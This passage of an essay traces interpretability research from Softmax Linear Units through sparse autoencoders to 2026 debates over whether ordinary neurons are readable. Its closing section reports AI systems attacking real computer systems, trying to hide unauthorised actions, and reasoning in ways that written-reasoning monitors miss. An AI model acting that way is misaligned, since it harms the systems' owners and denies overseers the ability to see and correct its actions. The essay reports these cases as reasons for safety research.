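One reader objected that scientists can rarely say in advance how a major discovery will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Another reader replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could substantially reduce the risks from AI even if nobody solved the whole problem.

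The essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. It argues that knowing a network's mechanisms makes it much easier to work out what it is really doing, and that researchers are finding simpler circuits that describe models more faithfully. The disappointing results with sparse autoencoders do not refute this, because they concern one method. But they do show that researchers can spend a long time improving a measure without learning whether they understand a model any better.

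"Softmax Linear Units" gives some support to both sides. Its main measure proved unreliable, as Nanda's team might have expected, but open-ended exploration led by Olah produced its account of what neurons do in early, middle and late layers.

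## What became of the idea after 2022

*Softmax Linear Units* argued that changing a model's architecture can make its neurons easier to read, and attributed the difficulty of reading them to superposition. Within sixteen months, Anthropic had given up on the architecture but kept the explanation. In 2026, several researchers challenged the explanation.

### Why Anthropic turned to dictionary learning

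The toy-models paper of September 2022 replaced the SoLU paper's short account of superposition. It added a third remedy, which combined the two already known, changing the architecture and dictionary learning. Anthropic's team tried all three. In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues, including Hume and Olah, reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that changing the architecture had failed in an unexpected way. They had expected a model without superposition to predict text badly but at least be easy to interpret, and therefore valuable for research.

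To test this, they trained models with the greatest possible sparsity, in which only one neuron could be active at a time. These models had no superposition, because they couldn't spread a feature over several neurons, but their neurons still had several meanings.

To see why, suppose that each position in a text has one of four equally common features, A to D, and that each feature determines a different next token. The model has a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

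If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and has no loss there. On the other three quarters of the text, it splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for a loss of ln 3. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the neuron with two meanings because its average loss is lower.

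The advantage grows with the number of features. With 100 equally common features and no neuron, the loss is 4.61. A neuron that fires on one feature lowers it to 4.55, while a neuron that fires on any 50 of them lowers it to 3.91. The second neuron helps more because a yes-or-no signal carries the most information when the answer is yes half the time. The 50 features don't need to have anything in common.

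This result depends on the loss function. Under mean squared error, the two four-feature cases tie at exactly 0.5, so nothing pushes the neuron towards a second meaning. Language models don't train on squared error, but a model that reconstructs another model's activations can. Bricken and colleagues therefore left the transformer as it was and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

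Here x is the list of neuron activations on one token, b is a constant, each d is the direction of a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises the squared error of the reconstruction and the sum of the f's, and the second penalty keeps most f's at zero. The team applied this to a one-layer model with 512 neurons, using 8 billion samples of its activations, and concentrated on a run with 4,096 features. They chose a fairly weak method partly because a stronger one might recover features that the transformer could not access.

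The one-neuron example is a serious problem for anyone hoping that a better SoLU would make every neuron interpretable. A layer with one active neuron is the extreme case of what softmax encourages, so even SoLU without its extra LayerNorm would probably have left many neurons with several meanings. But the model in the example has far too few neurons. A real layer can have thousands active at once, and the argument doesn't show how many of those will have several meanings. It is compatible with the 2022 result, in which SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons but not to 100%.

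### SoLU models as a test bed

After leaving Anthropic, Nanda released several small SoLU models for other researchers to use and published Neuroscope, a collection of the 20 text samples on which each neuron fires most strongly.

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, used these to automate the work that Anthropic's evaluators had done by eye. They chose a SoLU model because they expected more of its neurons to have a single meaning. It had six layers with 3,072 neurons each, 18,432 in all. For each neuron, their program:

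1. took ten of the 20 samples and cut each one down to the shortest passage that kept at least half of the neuron's activation;
2. blanked out the remaining tokens one at a time to see which of them mattered;
3. asked a second language model for likely substitutes, and kept those on which the neuron still fired;
4. merged the results into a graph of the tokens that set the neuron off and the context they need.

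One graph shows a neuron that fires on "everyone" when "except" comes before it. Processing the whole model took about 48 hours on a single processor, or just over nine seconds per neuron.

A graph also makes predictions, so Foote and colleagues tested it on the ten samples they had held back, where it beat two simpler methods. This was stricter than the 2022 test, which required only a plausible rule. But the held-back samples were also among the 20 that activated the neuron most strongly, so a graph could score well and still miss what the neuron does when it fires weakly. The experiments included no ordinary model for comparison, so they don't show how much SoLU helped.

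### Later models built to be readable

Other researchers kept trying to design interpretable models, but mostly not by changing the activation function. Part of a 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues covers such designs, including models with sparse features, sparse weights and sparse attention.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained sparse-weight transformers, in which most weights have to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. This makes a model of a given size less capable, since it has far fewer weights to work with, but it leaves smaller circuits to trace. SoLU did not offer that benefit, because a SoLU neuron may have one meaning and still connect to every dimension of the residual stream.

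In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026), the constraint falls on how many neurons can take part. A gating network scores a very large pool of neurons and selects eight, and the layer adds up their outputs:

output = Σ gᵢ wᵢ(out) (wᵢ(in) · z)

Here z is the vector coming into the layer, the w's are a neuron's input and output weights, and g is the score from the gating network. The full design runs several such selections side by side. There is no activation function. When Schug added one, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 18.2 to 21.1 with ReLU and to 20.8 with GeLU.

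For the same amount of computation, these models predicted text better than ordinary ones, but they needed many more parameters. In the largest models, each token used less than 0.1% of the parameters in these layers. The experiments went up to 4 billion parameters, while the largest SoLU model had 50 billion.

The evidence on readability is more limited. Schug trained a four-layer model on simple children's stories, recorded which neurons the gating network chose for each token, and looked for tokens with similar choices. The choices for "Max" resembled those for other names, and the choices for "dog" resembled those for other animals. "Wore" had no close match, and the nearest tokens had no obvious connection to it. Schug studied groups of neurons, so the results can't be compared with the 2022 percentages.

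Both designs avoid the problem with SoLU's extra LayerNorm, which could make spread-out features large again after SoLU had made them small. A missing connection or an unselected neuron contributes exactly zero, so rescaling cannot restore its contribution. However, neither design forces a neuron to have only one meaning, and the argument about the single neuron applies to both.

### The case that ordinary neurons were readable all along

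In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of ordinary language models gave as sparse a description of the models' computations as sparse autoencoders did, so researchers could trace circuits through the neurons directly.

Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped introduce superposition to the field and wrote *Zoom In* with Olah and others in 2020. On 15 October 2026, he made a broader attack in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that he and his coauthors had misread their evidence. Their main example was a car feature that InceptionV1 seemed to store across several dog neurons and recover later. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that this was the only such circuit he ever saw.

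He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn, keeping the network's size and training data the same. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer, but 99–100% of the neurons in the retrained network's last layer were easy to interpret. He then varied the size 300-fold. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, with one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. If networks used superposition to save space, the smaller ones should instead have mixed more unrelated things together.

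Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons extending from one meaning to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its meanings were unrelated.

His main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The audits count neuron poles, which are the positive and negative signs of a neuron's output. In many recent models, a neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative because the neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, after passing one through an activation function. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about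 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even on its most generous measure.

He warns that the 90% depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as a single function. A neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. It also seemed to have some unrelated functions, but in many of those cases it was predicting the word "boat". The researchers' tool had missed this because it looked only at earlier text.

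In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs (the experts). When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of the experts' active neurons on each token and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They then traced what drove each neuron and which later parts of the model used its output, and grouped the results. Most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than any other, though some were polysemantic.

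Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested how well the descriptions predicted the neuron's behavior. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also removed each neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

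Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), which came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme on 23 November. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires in questions about password-cracking software and the Gospels. It promotes "John" in both, for the program John the Ripper in the first and the evangelist in the second. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

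In the one-neuron example from 2023, a neuron that fires on A and B has to promote both tokens every time, because nothing else in the model can tell the two apart. In a large model, other neurons can distinguish them, and this kind of ambiguity seems to be rare.

The studies measured different things, and none of their figures can be set directly against the 2022 ones.

| Study | Models | What counted as success | Result |
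|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | Ordinary, 1 to 40 layers | One rule explains 80% of a neuron's strongest firings | about 35% |
| Elhage and colleagues | SoLU, 1 to 40 layers | Same | about 60% |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | A pole has one main job, often with related offshoots | about 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | A description separates a neuron's texts from random ones | 95% accuracy |
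| Shone and Dunlap | Including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | A neuron doesn't add two unrelated concepts at once | about 99% or more of cases |

An evaluator in 2022 would probably have failed the "John" neuron, since no simple rule about the input covers both hacking tools and scripture. Counting poles separately also helps, because a neuron with one meaning when positive and another when negative counts as two clean poles. But the Goodfire paper also tests descriptions on text where the neuron does not fire, which the 2022 evaluators seldom saw. Random text is an easy comparison, though, because a passage about the *Titanic* is much easier to tell from a random web page than from a passage about another ship.

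### Replies from critics

The most detailed reply so far is about sparsity. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) took the 2.9% rise in loss as a limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within it. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. Even if every neuron has a clear label, that is too many labels for a person to read to understand one prediction.

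inneratom-ai also found that the 7.8% figure leaves out an expert that processes every token, which Goodfire had kept intact. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. If all the neurons compete in one ranking, 12% are enough. This makes the result less striking but doesn't overturn it. The 2.9% itself may be less modest than it sounds, since loss falls slowly as models grow and a few percent can separate models of quite different sizes. *LLMs are not already clean* did not test the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, and a labelling study was to follow.

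Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), objects to the choice of texts. Researchers want interpretability mainly for situations that nobody anticipated, so the essay proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, on attempts to get around a model's safety training, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Bolukbasi and colleagues had earlier raised a similar concern about narrow sets of texts. A neuron that looks easy to interpret on web pages could behave differently on a malicious prompt.

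Linsefors (2026) takes a position between the two sides in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, arguing that models probably compress features in something like superposition, but in the residual stream rather than the MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that the stream needs compression more because it has fewer dimensions than a layer has neurons, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

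Anthropic's own researchers still treated neurons as polysemantic in August 2026. But in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) set out to study a difficulty that also comes from the residual stream. They point out that even with a perfect list of features, the features would have to communicate through that narrow stream, and some would appear connected when the connection does nothing useful. SoLU would not help with this, because it acts only on MLP neurons.

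### What this means for SoLU

If Cammarata is right about language models, the blinded comparison of 2022 still stands, because the evaluators judged SoLU and ordinary neurons in the same way and the gap was too large to be chance. But the ordinary models' low score would mostly reflect the evaluators' tools and two-minute limit, and SoLU would have solved a problem that better tools could solve without changing the model. The extra LayerNorm would also have had no superposition to bring back, so it would more likely have restored performance by making the model easier to train, as Elhage and colleagues had originally intended.

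Oddly, his results on InceptionV1 support the SoLU paper's practical claim. Changes to the architecture clearly made neurons easier to interpret, although engineers had designed those changes only to help networks learn better.

If he is wrong and MLP layers do rely on superposition, researchers would still need dictionary learning or something like it, even with SoLU. SoLU's extra LayerNorm can preserve the hidden features, and Anthropic's experiments with one active neuron suggest that even a much stricter activation function would leave some neurons with several meanings. Running Goodfire's tests on pairs of models that differ only in the activation function, as Anthropic's did in 2022, would be the most direct way to find out what SoLU changed.

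### Anthropic's change of priorities

The neuron studies have had some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons chosen by an AI agent or a simple similarity search generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found that adding a neuron's output to the model's activations steered behaviour about as well as trained methods.

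Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the goal that motivated SoLU. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

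One reason is that reading what a model writes may be becoming a less reliable way to supervise it. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore wants to catch misaligned reasoning in a model's activations when it doesn't appear in the text.

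Another reason is the number of incidents to investigate. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic's researchers now spend much of their time working out what was happening inside a model during these incidents.
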